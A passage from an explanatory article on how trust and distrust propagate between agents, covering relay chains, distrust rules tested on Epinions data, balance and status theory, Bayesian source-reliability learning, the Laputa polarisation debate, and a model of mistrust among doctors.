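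As before, doubling a reliability and subtracting 1 turns it into a trust value. The result here is:

trust value of the chain = (2p1 - 1) × (2p2 - 1)

So trust values multiply, and the same holds for longer chains.

| Relays | Trust value of the chain | Reliability of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each right 90% of the time | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Five, each right 90% of the time | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Ten, each right 90% of the time | 0.11 | 0.55 |
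| Two, each right 10% of the time | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Five, each right 10% of the time | -0.33 | 0.34 |

Two relays that are nearly always wrong restore the message most of the time, because the second usually undoes the first one's reversal. But even good relays make some errors, so a message becomes less reliable as it passes through more of them. A chain's trust value is never further from 0 than that of any relay in it, so a single relay that reports at random, with a trust value of 0, makes the whole chain uninformative.

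Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer, in *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network*, also multiply trust along a path. Their agents pass requests for recommendations, such as books, from neighbour to neighbour until someone can answer. Trust runs from 0 to 1 in this model, so two bad relays cannot cancel out. If we treat the values as reliabilities, the product is the probability that no relay made a mistake, which leaves out the cases where two mistakes cancel. The omission hardly matters for two relays at 0.9, where the product is 0.81 and the probability of a correct answer is 0.82, but for two relays at 0.1 the product is 0.01 and the probability of a correct answer is still 0.82.

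The multiplication rule also requires the relays' errors to be independent. If two relays are each right 90% of the time and always garble the same messages, their errors cancel and the chain is always right. The chain is right only 80% of the time if they never garble the same message.

The rule also does not cover relays that want the listener to be wrong. Suppose two such relays both know the truth. The first reverses a true report, and the second passes it on unchanged because it is now false. The listener receives a false report, even though the two negative trust values multiply to a positive one.

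### Vouching for a person

B can relay a fact to A, such as what it heard about the bridge, or it can vouch for C by telling A what it thinks of C. A uses that opinion to decide how to treat C's own reports.

Suppose A's trust in B and B's trust in C are both -0.8. Multiplying them gives A a trust value of +0.64 for C. But A's low value for B reflects how often B is wrong about bridges, and B's opinions of other agents may have nothing to do with that. What A needs to know is how often B distrusts reliable agents and how often it distrusts unreliable ones. If A starts with a 50% probability that C is reliable, B's distrust of C changes it as follows:

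| Share of reliable agents B distrusts | Share of unreliable agents B distrusts | Probability that C is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% |

If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, multiplying the two negative weights makes A trust C. That sign is right only if B tends to distrust reliable sources. If B's distrust comes from old grudges, B is as likely to distrust a good source as a bad one, so A should leave its view of C unchanged. If B is unreliable about bridges but a good judge of people, A should distrust C too.

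B could distrust reliable people and trust unreliable ones if it judges them by a faulty instrument. Suppose B's instrument is right about 10% of bridges and C's is right about 90%, with independent errors. The two agree only 18% of the time. B believes its own instrument, so it gives C a trust value of 2 × 0.18 - 1 = -0.64, which is the product of the two true values, -0.8 and 0.8. A can recover C's true value by dividing B's opinion by its own trust in B, since -0.64 ÷ -0.8 = 0.8. Multiplying them instead gives 0.51, so multiplication is too cautious even in the most favourable case.

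*A novel approach to propagating distrust* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) describes three kinds of people whom users of a recommendation site might distrust: self-serving people such as spammers, careless people with loud opinions, and "polar opposites", such as supporters of a rival political party. Only the opinions of polar opposites are worth inverting. Borgs and colleagues point out that few people would choose a doctor because that doctor is distrusted by people they distrust.

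### Three rules tested on Epinions

Guha and colleagues saw two defensible ways to treat a chain of distrust. Perhaps B's values are so opposed to A's that A should like whomever B dislikes. Or perhaps A thinks B's judgement is poor and B thinks C's is poorer still, in which case A should distrust C strongly. They did not settle the question by argument, but compared three rules on data from the review site Epinions. The rules differ in what A concludes if A trusts B, B distrusts C, and C distrusts D:

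| Rule | A's view of C | A's view of D |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | None | None |
| One-step distrust | Distrust | None |
| Propagated distrust | Distrust | Trust |

The trust-only rule ignores every distrust link. Under one-step distrust, trust can pass through any number of links, but a distrust link counts only at the end of a chain. If A trusts B and B distrusts C, A accepts B's low opinion of C and disregards C's opinions of others. Propagated distrust multiplies the signs of all the links in the chain.

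The Epinions data covered 131,829 users and 841,372 links, 85% of them trust. Epinions paid reviewers according to how often people read their reviews, and it introduced distrust links partly because some reviewers were gaming the system. For each of 3,250 links, Guha and colleagues hid the link and predicted its sign from the rest. Always guessing "trust" would be wrong only 15% of the time, so they also reported errors on a balanced subset of 498 trust and 498 distrust links.

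They tried each rule in 27 versions. In the version with the lowest error, opinions spread in several ways besides moving forward along links. For example, if two users trusted the same reviewer, each could pick up the other's further choices. The errors in this version were:

| Rule | Error on all 3,250 links | Error on the balanced 996 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess trust | 15% | 50% |
| Trust only | 7.7% | 18.0% |
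| One-step distrust | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Propagated distrust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

One-step distrust did best, and propagating distrust further was no better than ignoring distrust. One-step distrust led by 3.3 percentage points on the balanced subset, or about 33 links. It also came first in all nine versions that kept only the result of the last propagation step. Results were mixed in the versions that added up the results of every step and gave longer chains less weight. In one of these, the error on all links was 7.4% with propagated distrust and 9.2% with one-step distrust.

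Propagated distrust could also fail badly. Its error was 36.5%, more than twice that of always guessing "trust", when opinions travelled only forward along links and a single site-wide proportion determined how many people each user trusted. One-step distrust had an error of 11.9% under the same conditions.

Most of the hidden pairs were only two links apart, so the test provides little evidence about long chains. It also measures how well a rule predicts whom users will trust, which is different from how well it identifies accurate reviewers.

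### Enemies of enemies, or people of low standing

Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg (2010), in *Predicting Positive and Negative Links in Online Social Networks*, cut the error on a balanced set of Epinions links to 6.6% without propagating trust or distrust over long distances. Their model used each user's counts of positive and negative links, and the ways in which third parties connected the two users. The comparison with Guha and colleagues' 14.7% somewhat favours the 2010 model, because the pairs in its test had at least 25 contacts in common.

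The model can also be used to test the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. If A distrusts B and B distrusts C, structural balance predicts that A will trust C. In the rival theory, which Leskovec and colleagues call status, a positive link indicates that the giver ranks the recipient above itself, and a negative link that it ranks the recipient below. Status therefore predicts that A will distrust C, because A ranks B below itself and B ranks C lower still.

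The researchers fitted the model to data from Epinions, from the technology site Slashdot, where users label one another friends or foes, and from votes on who should become a Wikipedia administrator. On all three sites, two negative links in a row were evidence for a negative link from A to C, as status theory predicts, with coefficients of -0.73, -0.59 and -0.77. Two positive links in a row, where the theories agree, had positive coefficients.

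These coefficients might only show that unpopular people attract distrust from everyone. A companion paper, *Signed Networks in Social Media* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010), allowed for this by comparing each new link with how often its giver usually gave trust and how often its recipient usually received it. Epinions had 11,215 cases in which A already distrusted B, B distrusted C, and A then rated C. A trusted C in only 23% of them, less often than either A's or C's usual rate would predict.

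There are 16 possible arrangements of links to a third party. Status theory correctly predicted whether trust would be above or below the giver's usual rate in 14 of them, and above or below the recipient's in 13. Balance theory was correct in 8 and 7, about as many as expected by chance. Leskovec and colleagues also searched whole networks for large-scale patterns, and found good evidence of an overall ranking but essentially none of a division into two hostile camps.

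Balance did better where people rated each other. On Epinions, users who responded to a trust link chose trust 97% of the time, whereas status predicts that they would choose distrust. Users who responded to a distrust link chose trust 69% of the time, which is more than balance predicts but still below the site's overall share of 85%. Reciprocal links made up only 3–5% of all links.

The case against balance is weaker when researchers ignore the direction of links and count triangles. On Epinions, Leskovec and colleagues found more triangles of three mutual enemies than expected if the signs were shuffled at random among all the links. Hao and Kovács (2023), in *Proper network randomization is key to assessing social balance*, objected that this shuffling treats everyone as equally friendly. When they kept each person's expected numbers of positive and negative links the same, triangles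 of three enemies were rarer than chance on Epinions, Slashdot and two other networks, as structural balance predicts. The simpler shuffling also failed to detect balance in an artificial network they had built to be balanced.

Vaccario and colleagues found that the 2010 analysis counted some Slashdot triangles more than once when two users had rated each other. Counting each of the 579,565 distinct triangles once, instead of using the original total of 1,508,105, reversed two of the four conclusions about which types were unusually common.

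The question remains open for directed links. *Social balance in directed networks* (Hao, Platnick and Kovács, 2024) applied a similar test to five networks and found patterns that fit two proposed directed versions of balance. But according to Vaccario and colleagues, *Patterns of link reciprocity in directed, signed networks* (2024) found that a directed version explained the data consistently only under a looser definition.

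The saying covers two situations, which is part of the difficulty. A and C may both distrust B, or A may distrust B while B distrusts C. On Epinions, when A and C both distrusted B, A trusted C 63% of the time, more than A's own habits would predict. When A distrusted B and B distrusted C, A trusted C 23% of the time, as noted above. Counts that ignore direction combine the two situations, so they cannot show whether people multiply distrust along a chain.

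### Wrong signs and conflicting paths

Because trust values are multiplied along a chain, getting one sign wrong reverses the result. Suppose a listener believes that five relays each have a trust value of 0.8, but one of them is really at -0.8. The listener expects to be right 66% of the time but is right only 34% of the time, as is any agent that accepts its conclusions. If that relay's true value had been 0.4, the listener would have been overconfident but still right more often than wrong.

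A listener can allow for such mistakes by multiplying each trust value by 1 - 2q, where q is the probability that its sign is wrong. If q is 10% for each of the five relays, each value shrinks from 0.8 to 0.64, and the chain's trust value falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

The length of the chain matters too. Someone who cannot tell whether a rumour has passed through four habitual liars or five does not know whether to believe it. Guha and colleagues noticed that if a chain of trust and distrust loops back on itself with an odd number of negative links, repeated multiplication leads an agent to distrust itself.

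Two paths to the same agent can also conflict. Suppose A trusts B and C at 0.8 each, B trusts D at 0.8, and C distrusts D at -0.8. The path through B gives D a trust value of 0.64, so A should move its beliefs towards D's reports, but the path through C gives -0.64, so A should move them away. This can happen only in an unbalanced network, because the two paths form a loop with an odd number of negative links. Averaging the two values gives 0, so A treats D like a stranger even though B trusts D and C distrusts D.

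Relayed facts do not cause this conflict. If two copies of D's report reach A along paths with trust values of 0.64 and -0.64, A can invert the second copy, and the two will usually agree. A should not count them as independent evidence, though, because any mistake D made will be in both.

Walter and colleagues let an agent choose at random among the recommendations it receives, and it is more likely to choose one that arrived along a more trusted path. Borgs and colleagues instead calculate one score for each person by adding up others' opinions of them, weighted by those others' own scores, and they raise any negative total to 0. A person with a score of 0 has no influence, so distrust can cancel trust, but a distrusted person's distrust of someone else never counts in that other person's favour. Borgs and colleagues prove that this method always produces a single recommendation, even in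 networks with many loops. They accept that it ignores people whose views are the opposite of one's own, though their advice would be worth reversing.

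## How agents learn whom to trust

The examples so far gave each agent its trust values, but in practice an agent has to estimate them. Sometimes it finds out whether a source's past reports were right. Often nobody confirms the answer, and the agent can judge a source only by how plausible its reports sound. The calculations are simplest when beliefs are probabilities from 0 to 1. Trust values still run from -1 to +1.

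### Counting right and wrong reports

When an agent can check a source's reports, it can count them:

estimated reliability = (right reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)

The added 1 and 2 express an even prior, under which the agent initially considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. A stranger therefore starts with an estimated reliability of 0.5 and a trust value of 0. A source with 2 right reports and 8 wrong ones gets 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, and its trust value is 2 × 0.25 - 1 = -0.5. The prior also keeps log-odds weights finite when records are short, so a source that has been wrong in all five of its reports gets a weight of -1.79.

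The rule assumes that the source never changes. If someone repairs the source that was wrong 8 times out of 10, it needs seven correct reports in a row before its trust value rises above 0. If it had been wrong 80 times out of 100, it would need 61.

People can learn in roughly this way. Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, asked 123 American adults to imagine living on a planet where either a blue or a green policy was better. In each round, five experts from one of four news stations each endorsed a policy. The participants stated their confidence and then saw the right answer. They spent 28 rounds with each station. Experts at three stations were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Those at the fourth were right 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was better.

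By the end, participants on average inverted the advice from the station whose experts were right 25% of the time. Their accuracy at that station started at chance and rose almost to the level of their accuracy at the helpful station. They still leaned slightly towards the random station's advice, and most did not correct for the blue bias. A Bayesian counting model with separate counts for the two colours fitted their answers well. In the model, their average starting estimate of an expert's reliability was 0.60, a trust value of +0.2.

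Clear feedback mattered. In a second experiment, 111 people received as feedback only the votes of another panel, whose experts were right 75% of the time. With the misleading station, they did worse than chance in the first half of the rounds and about as well as chance in the second.

### Trust that rises slowly and falls fast

The recommendation model of Walter and colleagues uses a running score instead of counts. An agent tries a book that a neighbour recommended, and the outcome is +1 if it likes the book and -1 if it does not. The score starts at 0 and changes like this:

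after a good outcome: new score = γ × old score + (1 - γ)

after a bad outcome: new score = (1 - γ) × old score - γ

If γ (gamma) is above 0.5, trust falls faster than it builds. With γ at 0.8, three good recommendations raise the score to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49. A bad recommendation then drops it to -0.70, and the neighbour needs six good ones to get back above 0.49.

The agent then rescales the score to between 0 and 1 and uses it to choose among recommendations. Walter and colleagues simulated 100 agents on random networks and compared them with agents who gave every recommendation an equal chance. When half the agents had one set of tastes and half had the opposite, agents without trust liked and disliked their choices equally often. Agents with trust and enough links liked almost everything they chose. Chains of trust formed between agents with the same tastes, although no agent knew anything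 about the network beyond its neighbours. A minority with unusual tastes also did well until it shrank to about 10% of the agents and its members were no longer connected to one another. Trust also helped less when tastes were so varied that few agents had anyone similar to learn from.

Walter and colleagues estimate that trust settles at the similarity between two agents' tastes. That is right if the tastes are identical or opposite, but in between, the score settles lower because trust falls faster than it rises. With γ at 0.8, a neighbour whose recommendations are good 80% of the time has an average score of 0, and one whose recommendations are good 70% of the time averages -0.26. In their model, a lower score only makes the agent less likely to pick the neighbour's recommendations. If the agent instead inverted recommendations from neighbours with negative scores, it would do the opposite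 of what a source that is right 70% of the time recommends. Losing trust quickly is a sensible precaution when agents only avoid the sources they distrust, but inverting a source's recommendations requires an unbiased estimate of its reliability. Setting γ to 0.5 gives one, since the average score is then 2p - 1 for a source with reliability p.

### Judging a source by its claim

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a bridge is safe, and a source says it is unsafe. Nobody is going to test the bridge. The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the source is good, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is bad, meaning right 10% of the time. Its average reliability is 0.66, a trust value of +0.32. The report bears on both questions at once, so the agent has to consider four possibilities:

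| Possibility | Probability beforehand | Chance of hearing "unsafe" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bridge, good source | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 |
| Safe bridge, bad source | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| Unsafe bridge, good source | 0.07 | 0.9 | 0.063 |
| Unsafe bridge, bad source | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.372. The two rows with a safe bridge make up 82% of that, so the agent's belief falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. The two rows with a good source make up 34%, so the source's average reliability falls to 0.37 and its trust value to -0.26. One unwelcome report has turned the agent's trust from positive to negative while barely changing its belief about the bridge. If the source now answers a separate question on which the agent has no view, the agent will lean towards the opposite answer.

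Trust can become negative only because the agent allowed for a source that is worse than chance. In a rival model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, an unreliable source answers at random. If the bad source in the example is right 50% of the time, the same report lowers the agent's belief to 0.72 and its trust in the source from +0.56 to +0.37. That trust cannot fall below 0, however often the source contradicts the agent.

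Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people use the source to judge a claim and the claim to judge its source. Some participants rated how convincing they found claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" from 0 to 10, then rated them again after learning who had made them. Others rated the source before and after hearing the claim. The source might be a nurse or a drug addict, and the claim might be expected or unexpected. The table gives the average changes.

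| | First study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after learning that a reliable source made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after learning that an unreliable source made it | -0.72 | -1.73 |
| Source, after it made an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Source, after it made an unexpected claim | -1.12 | -0.20 |

The last estimate in the replication was too uncertain to show a fall. In a further experiment with 416 people, nobody mentioned reliability. Participants heard a source make one claim and then rated a second, neutral claim. They rated the second claim 0.64 points higher if the first had been expected.

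These results are good evidence that people judge sources by how plausible their claims are, at least when they know little else about the sources, but weaker evidence for inversion. Participants' ratings of how convincing a claim was fell when an unreliable source made it, as they should if people think such sources are worse than chance. But someone can find a claim less convincing from a drug addict without thinking it any less likely to be true.

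### Laputa

Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, philosophers at Lund University, built this kind of reasoning into Laputa, a model of whole networks. All its agents consider the same yes-or-no question. They can send one another "yes" or "no", and each also has a private source, called inquiry, which might be an instrument or an outside informant.

Trust in Laputa is a curve that spreads an agent's belief over every possible reliability from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). The average of the curve, r, is the source's expected reliability. An agent with belief b in yes that hears "yes" updates as follows:

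new belief = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 - b) × (1 - r))

new height of the curve at reliability x = old height × (b × x + (1 - b) × (1 - x)), rescaled so that the total is 1

The second formula extends the counting rule to reports that nobody can check. If the agent is certain of yes and starts with a flat curve, hearing "yes" raises the source's expected reliability from 1/2 to 2/3, as one confirmed report would. If b is 0.9, expected reliability rises only to 0.63, because the agent still sees a 10% chance that the report was wrong. If b is 0.5, expected reliability stays at 1/2.

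Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, worked out which way belief and trust move after a single message:

| | Message the agent expected | Message it did not expect |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source (r above 0.5) | View strengthens, trust rises | View weakens, trust falls |
| Distrusted source (r below 0.5) | View weakens, trust rises | View strengthens, trust falls |

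In the bottom right cell, a distrusted source contradicts the agent. The agent then becomes surer of its own view and trusts the source even less. If the source keeps contradicting it, the rules don't stop this process before the agent reaches certainty. Some modellers set trust directly from the distance between two agents' beliefs instead of calculating it from probabilities.

### Honest agents who end up opposed

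In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, Olsson (2013) used Laputa to simulate 1,000 groups in which everyone could hear everyone else and nobody had an outside source. The agents started out leaning slightly towards yes, trusted one another and stated only what they believed. After ten rounds, almost all of them were nearly certain of yes. Social psychologists call this group polarisation, but Olsson later called it escalation, which avoids confusion with a group splitting into opposed camps.

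Groups split when agents trusted liars or distrusted honest speakers. When agents distrusted liars, they escalated as the honest and trusting groups did, because inverting a lie recovers the speaker's real opinion. Olsson identified the splits by looking at a sample of groups on screen, since the program's overall statistics did not show them.

He also followed one pair step by step. Both agents were honest and initially believed yes, but each put the other's reliability at 0.38, a trust value of -0.24. Each argued for yes, and each took the other's argument as evidence for no. The second agent's belief fell far enough that it started arguing for no, which the first took as evidence for yes. Although neither lied or learned anything about the world, the first ended up certain of yes and the second certain of no, and each trusted the other less than at the start.

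A message in this example stands for a new argument. Olsson preferred that reading because otherwise agents would keep responding to the same opinion each time someone repeated it. He also assumed that the arguments are sound, at least in the speaker's eyes. A listener who can examine a sound argument for yes seems to have little reason to treat it as evidence for no. Inverting a message makes more sense when the listener has only the speaker's word.

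### The dispute over what Laputa leaves out

Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested the model much more widely. Each group had 50 agents, who talked for 30 rounds and also consulted private sources that were right about 60% of the time. Combining five patterns of starting belief with 57 settings of trust gave 285 kinds of group. All of them polarised, most as far as possible. In groups that started undecided, about half the agents became certain of the wrong answer.

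Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause. Groups still polarised when trust was held fixed, though more slowly. They also polarised when agents had to consult their private source before speaking again, which ruled out simple repetition as the cause. The researchers concluded that Bayesian agents fall short of full rationality because they can't respond to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one is reasoning. They argued that an agent should trust its own inquiry less when an equally careful colleague disagrees, but a Laputa agent lowers only its trust in the colleague.

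Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, replied that this change would not help. Groups in his earlier study had polarised without any inquiry, so lowering the agents' trust in their inquiry could not have made a difference. Pallavicini and colleagues had also not given an exact rule or simulated one. Olsson attributed the polarisation to two features of the model: agents judge messages by how expected they are, and they allow for sources that are worse than chance. He considered both features reasonable and concluded that polarisation can be rational.

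His main example has two listeners, Mary and John, who initially assign probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 to the answer being yes. Both repeatedly hear "yes" from the same source, and both start with the same probability distribution over its reliability, with a mean of 0.5. The first message doesn't change their beliefs about the answer, but it raises Mary's estimate of the source's reliability to 0.51 and lowers John's to 0.49. From the second message on, Mary treats "yes" as evidence for yes, while John treats it as evidence for no. After 20 rounds, they are almost certain of opposite answers.

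Olsson adds that accuracy, which he measures by the average belief in the true answer, can increase as agents polarise. If yes is true and John starts at 0.1, the average rises from 0.425 to 0.5 as the two move apart. But the pair becomes less accurate when measured by squared distance from the truth, which forecasters often use and which penalises confident errors more heavily. On that measure, their average error grows from 0.44 to 0.50.

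The larger study's set-up may also explain part of its result. A Laputa agent speaks only when its belief passes a threshold, and a threshold below 0.5 makes it say the opposite of what it believes. Pallavicini and colleagues describe thresholds spread evenly except for a narrow gap around 0.5. If that description is literal, about half the links carried misleading messages, regardless of how much the listeners trusted the speakers. Olsson had already found that such a mismatch can divide a group.

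### Forgetting why a source lost trust

Laputa's agents only approximate Bayesian reasoning, though both sides of the dispute treat them as properly Bayesian. After each message, they store a belief about the question and a curve for the source's reliability, but not the connection between the two. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) points out that models of this family depart from strict Bayesian reasoning in this way.

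The bridge example shows how much the shortcut matters. After the first "unsafe", there is a 17% chance that the bridge is unsafe and the source is good. An agent that stores only the two totals, 18% for an unsafe bridge and 34% for a good source, multiplies them and gets 6%. It has lost most of the possibility that it is wrong and the source is right. If the source repeats its finding from fresh inspections, with independent errors, the two ways of reasoning separate:

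| "Unsafe" reports | Belief that the bridge is safe, link remembered | Same belief, link forgotten | Trust, link remembered | Trust, link forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | -0.26 | -0.26 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.89 | -0.44 | -0.58 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.97 | -0.47 | -0.74 |

The agent that remembers the link never becomes more confident that the bridge is safe, even though it distrusts the source. The forgetful agent treats the second and third warnings as evidence that the bridge is safe.

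The same error produces the split between Mary and John. A strict Bayesian in John's place would stay at 0.25 however often the source said "yes". An accurate source would explain the messages if the answer is yes, an equally inaccurate source would explain them just as well if the answer is no, and John starts out thinking the two kinds of source equally likely. Strict Bayesians can still polarise if they begin with different views of the source as well as of the question. In another version of Olsson's example, John starts with an expected reliability of 0.46 and Mary with 0.54, and exact calculation drives them apart. So Olsson is right that rational agents can polarise, but his main example does not show it. Forgetting does not fully explain polarisation in large groups either, since they polarised with trust held fixed. Their agents also treated every neighbour as an independent witness,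 even after the neighbours had been talking to one another.

Pilgrim and colleagues consider the shortcut a sensible response to limited memory. Someone with 300 yes-or-no beliefs would need about 10^90 numbers to record every connection between them, but only 600 to store the beliefs separately. In their simulations, the shortcut was enough to produce several forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. Agents rated sources that agreed with them as more reliable and gave early evidence more weight than later evidence. Agents with opposite views moved further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence, even if they had started with the same trust in its sources. Agents who could hear only one source expected to learn more from one that agreed with them.

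This account predicts less bias in people who weigh all the evidence together at the end. In a mock presidential election run by the political scientist David Redlawsk, participants who judged information as it arrived came to like their preferred candidate more after reading something negative. Those he told to memorise the information came to like the candidate less. Pilgrim and colleagues reproduced this pattern by assuming that unreliable sources are right only 35% of the time. The match is suggestive, but they chose that figure after seeing the result. The memorisers also knew they would have to justify their choice, which may have made them more careful.

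### Early errors that last

An agent that judges sources by how plausible their claims seem can come to distrust a reliable one through bad luck. Vallinder and Olsson describe an agent whose own inquiry is right 60% of the time but begins with several wrong results. The agent comes to believe the wrong answer and to distrust its inquiry. It then takes correct results for further mistakes and enters what Vallinder and Olsson call a "spiral of distrust".

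Overconfidence gives some protection. In simulations of agents who did not communicate, agents whose own inquiry was right 60% of the time had a 70% larger gain in accuracy if they expected it to be right 70% of the time than if they expected the true figure. For agents who were right 80% of the time, a similar overestimate added only 9%, perhaps because they seldom have a long run of bad results.

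An agent can be misled without bad luck. Say a bridge is safe, and an agent with a perfect instrument starts with a belief of 0.1 that it is safe and a flat trust curve over the instrument's reliability. The first reading, "safe", leaves the agent's belief unchanged but lowers the instrument's expected reliability to 0.37. The second "safe" reading lowers the belief to 0.06. Under Laputa's rules, a perfect instrument can make the agent certain of a falsehood this way. A strict Bayesian would do better, but only by staying at 0.1. As with several sources whose signs are unknown, the agent cannot tell from the readings alone whether to believe them or reverse them, so it needs some questions whose answers it already knows.

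Checking outcomes creates a different problem if the agent can check advice only by following it. In the recommendation model, an agent updates its trust in a neighbour only after trying something that came through that neighbour. Suppose one bad book has cut the agent's trust in one neighbour to 0.15 on the model's 0-to-1 scale, while its trust in another is 0.95. With the model's randomness at a moderate setting, the agent picks the distrusted neighbour's recommendation less than 1% of the time. That neighbour therefore gets few chances to improve its record, and at a trust of exactly 0 it would get none. An agent can avoid this by trying distrusted sources now and then, or by scoring their reports without acting on them.

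Inversion makes the trap easier to escape if the agent later learns the answers, because the agent still uses the source's reports and can see when they start to be right. If it never learns the answers, inversion makes the trap worse, because the agent moves towards the opposite of what a repaired source tells it. Each further correct report then looks less plausible and lowers the agent's trust in the source further.

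## Distrust that grows with disagreement

An agent that never learns the right answers can still compare its neighbours' beliefs with its own, and trust each neighbour less the further apart the two beliefs are. This rule is simpler than keeping a trust curve for every source, as Laputa's agents do, and needs no record of past reports. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) found in *Scientific Polarization* that the rule can permanently divide a group of honest researchers who want the truth and share all their data.

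The motivating example was a long dispute over Lyme disease, which people catch from ticks. Since the early 1990s, doctors have disagreed about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help patients who still feel ill. Most physicians point to randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. A minority point to macaques that still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides treat Lyme patients, read the same articles and mostly seem to want to help. But the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority think industry interests have swayed their opponents.

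### Doctors who share their results

In the model, a group of doctors can use an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, or a new one, which works either slightly more or slightly less often. The new one is in fact better. Each doctor starts with a random belief that it is better, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. In each round, doctors with beliefs of 0.5 or more give the new treatment to n patients and report honestly how many recovered. The others use the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one. Every doctor hears every report.

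If the doctors take all reports at face value and apply Bayes' rule, the group always reaches consensus. It usually settles on the new treatment, but a run of bad results can push everyone below 0.5. Testing then stops, and the group never finds out that it is wrong.

O'Connor and Weatherall add mistrust by making each doctor unsure whether a colleague's reported result, E, really occurred. The doctor updates with a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

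new belief = q × (belief if E occurred) + (1 - q) × (belief if E did not occur)

Here q is the listener's probability that E occurred, given who reported it. It depends on d, the distance between the two doctors' beliefs, on m, the strength of mistrust, and on P(E), the probability the listener gave to E before hearing the report. The model has two versions:

ignoring: q = 1 - (d × m, or 1 if that is smaller) × (1 - P(E))

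anti-updating: q = 1 - d × m × (1 - P(E)), or 0 if that is larger

When two doctors agree exactly, d is 0 and q is 1, so the listener accepts the report in full. When d × m reaches 1, q equals P(E), and the report changes nothing. In the ignoring version, q stays at P(E) for any larger disagreement. With anti-updating, q keeps falling, and the listener thinks E less likely because this colleague reported it.

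### The trust value inside the formula

A little algebra turns these formulas into a trust value. Before the report, the listener's belief is already a weighted average of the same two conditional beliefs, with weights P(E) and 1 - P(E). The report therefore changes the belief by q - P(E) times the gap between them. Under full trust, q is 1 and the change is 1 - P(E) times that gap. Dividing one by the other and substituting the formula for q gives:

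change in belief = (1 - d × m) × change under full trust

The term 1 - dm acts as the trust value, where d is the distance between an agent's belief and a colleague's. It is 1 when the two beliefs are the same, 0 when d is 1/m, and negative beyond that in the anti-updating version.

Suppose m is 2 and a doctor gives a new treatment a 0.2 probability of being better, while a colleague gives it 0.9. The treatment works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse, and the colleague reports that one patient received it and recovered. Full trust would raise the doctor's belief by 0.073, to 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.273. But their beliefs differ by d = 0.7, so trust is 1 - 2 × 0.7 = -0.4. The doctor's belief stays at 0.2 in the ignoring version, and with anti-updating it falls by 0.4 × 0.073, to 0.171.

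This trust value applies only until q reaches 0, because a probability cannot be negative. The listener is then certain that the report is false, and the trust value is at its minimum of -P(E)/(1 - P(E)). The limit matters when a report gives an exact count from many patients, because any exact count is improbable, so P(E) is small and the minimum is close to 0. The table continues the same example.

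| Colleague's report | Belief under full trust | Belief with anti-updating | Effective trust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recovery in 1 patient | 0.273 | 0.171 | -0.40 |
| 7 recoveries in 10 | 0.559 | 0.170 | -0.08 |
| 30 recoveries in 50 | 0.935 | 0.182 | -0.03 |

The larger study would persuade the listener far more than the smaller one if she trusted it, but it has slightly less effect when she inverts it. She learns little from being sure that the number of recoveries was not 30, because it could still have been 29 or 31. Anti-updating in this model therefore works in small steps, which add up because the reports keep coming.

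### A race between persuasion and mistrust

Two doctors' beliefs can move further apart even while both move towards the truth. In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, one doctor starts with a belief of 0.6 and a sceptic with 0.3. The first doctor tries a treatment with a 60% success rate on 10 patients and reports 7 recoveries. With m at 2, the first doctor's belief rises to 0.88 and the sceptic's to 0.45. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so the sceptic gives the next report less weight.

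To be persuaded, the sceptic must pass 0.5 and start testing the treatment herself before her trust reaches zero. The table adds a second identical report and another sceptic, who starts at 0.25. Its trust values are those each sceptic will apply to the next report in the ignoring version.

| Reports so far | First doctor | Sceptic from 0.30 | Her trust | Sceptic from 0.25 | Her trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
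| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.503 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0 |

The first sceptic's belief rises just far enough for her to start testing the treatment. From then on she collects her own results, which she trusts completely. The first report also raised the second sceptic's belief, but it raised her colleague's more, and the gap between them is now wide enough that she ignores him. If no doctor with a belief closer to hers is testing the treatment, her belief will stay at 0.36 whatever the evidence.

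Once the believers are almost certain, they can no longer persuade anyone whose belief is below about 1 - 1/m. This threshold is 0.09 when m is 1.1, 0.33 when m is 1.5 and 0.5 when m is 2. If m is 1 or less, everyone keeps some influence on everyone else, and the group eventually agrees.

### Ignoring is enough to divide a group

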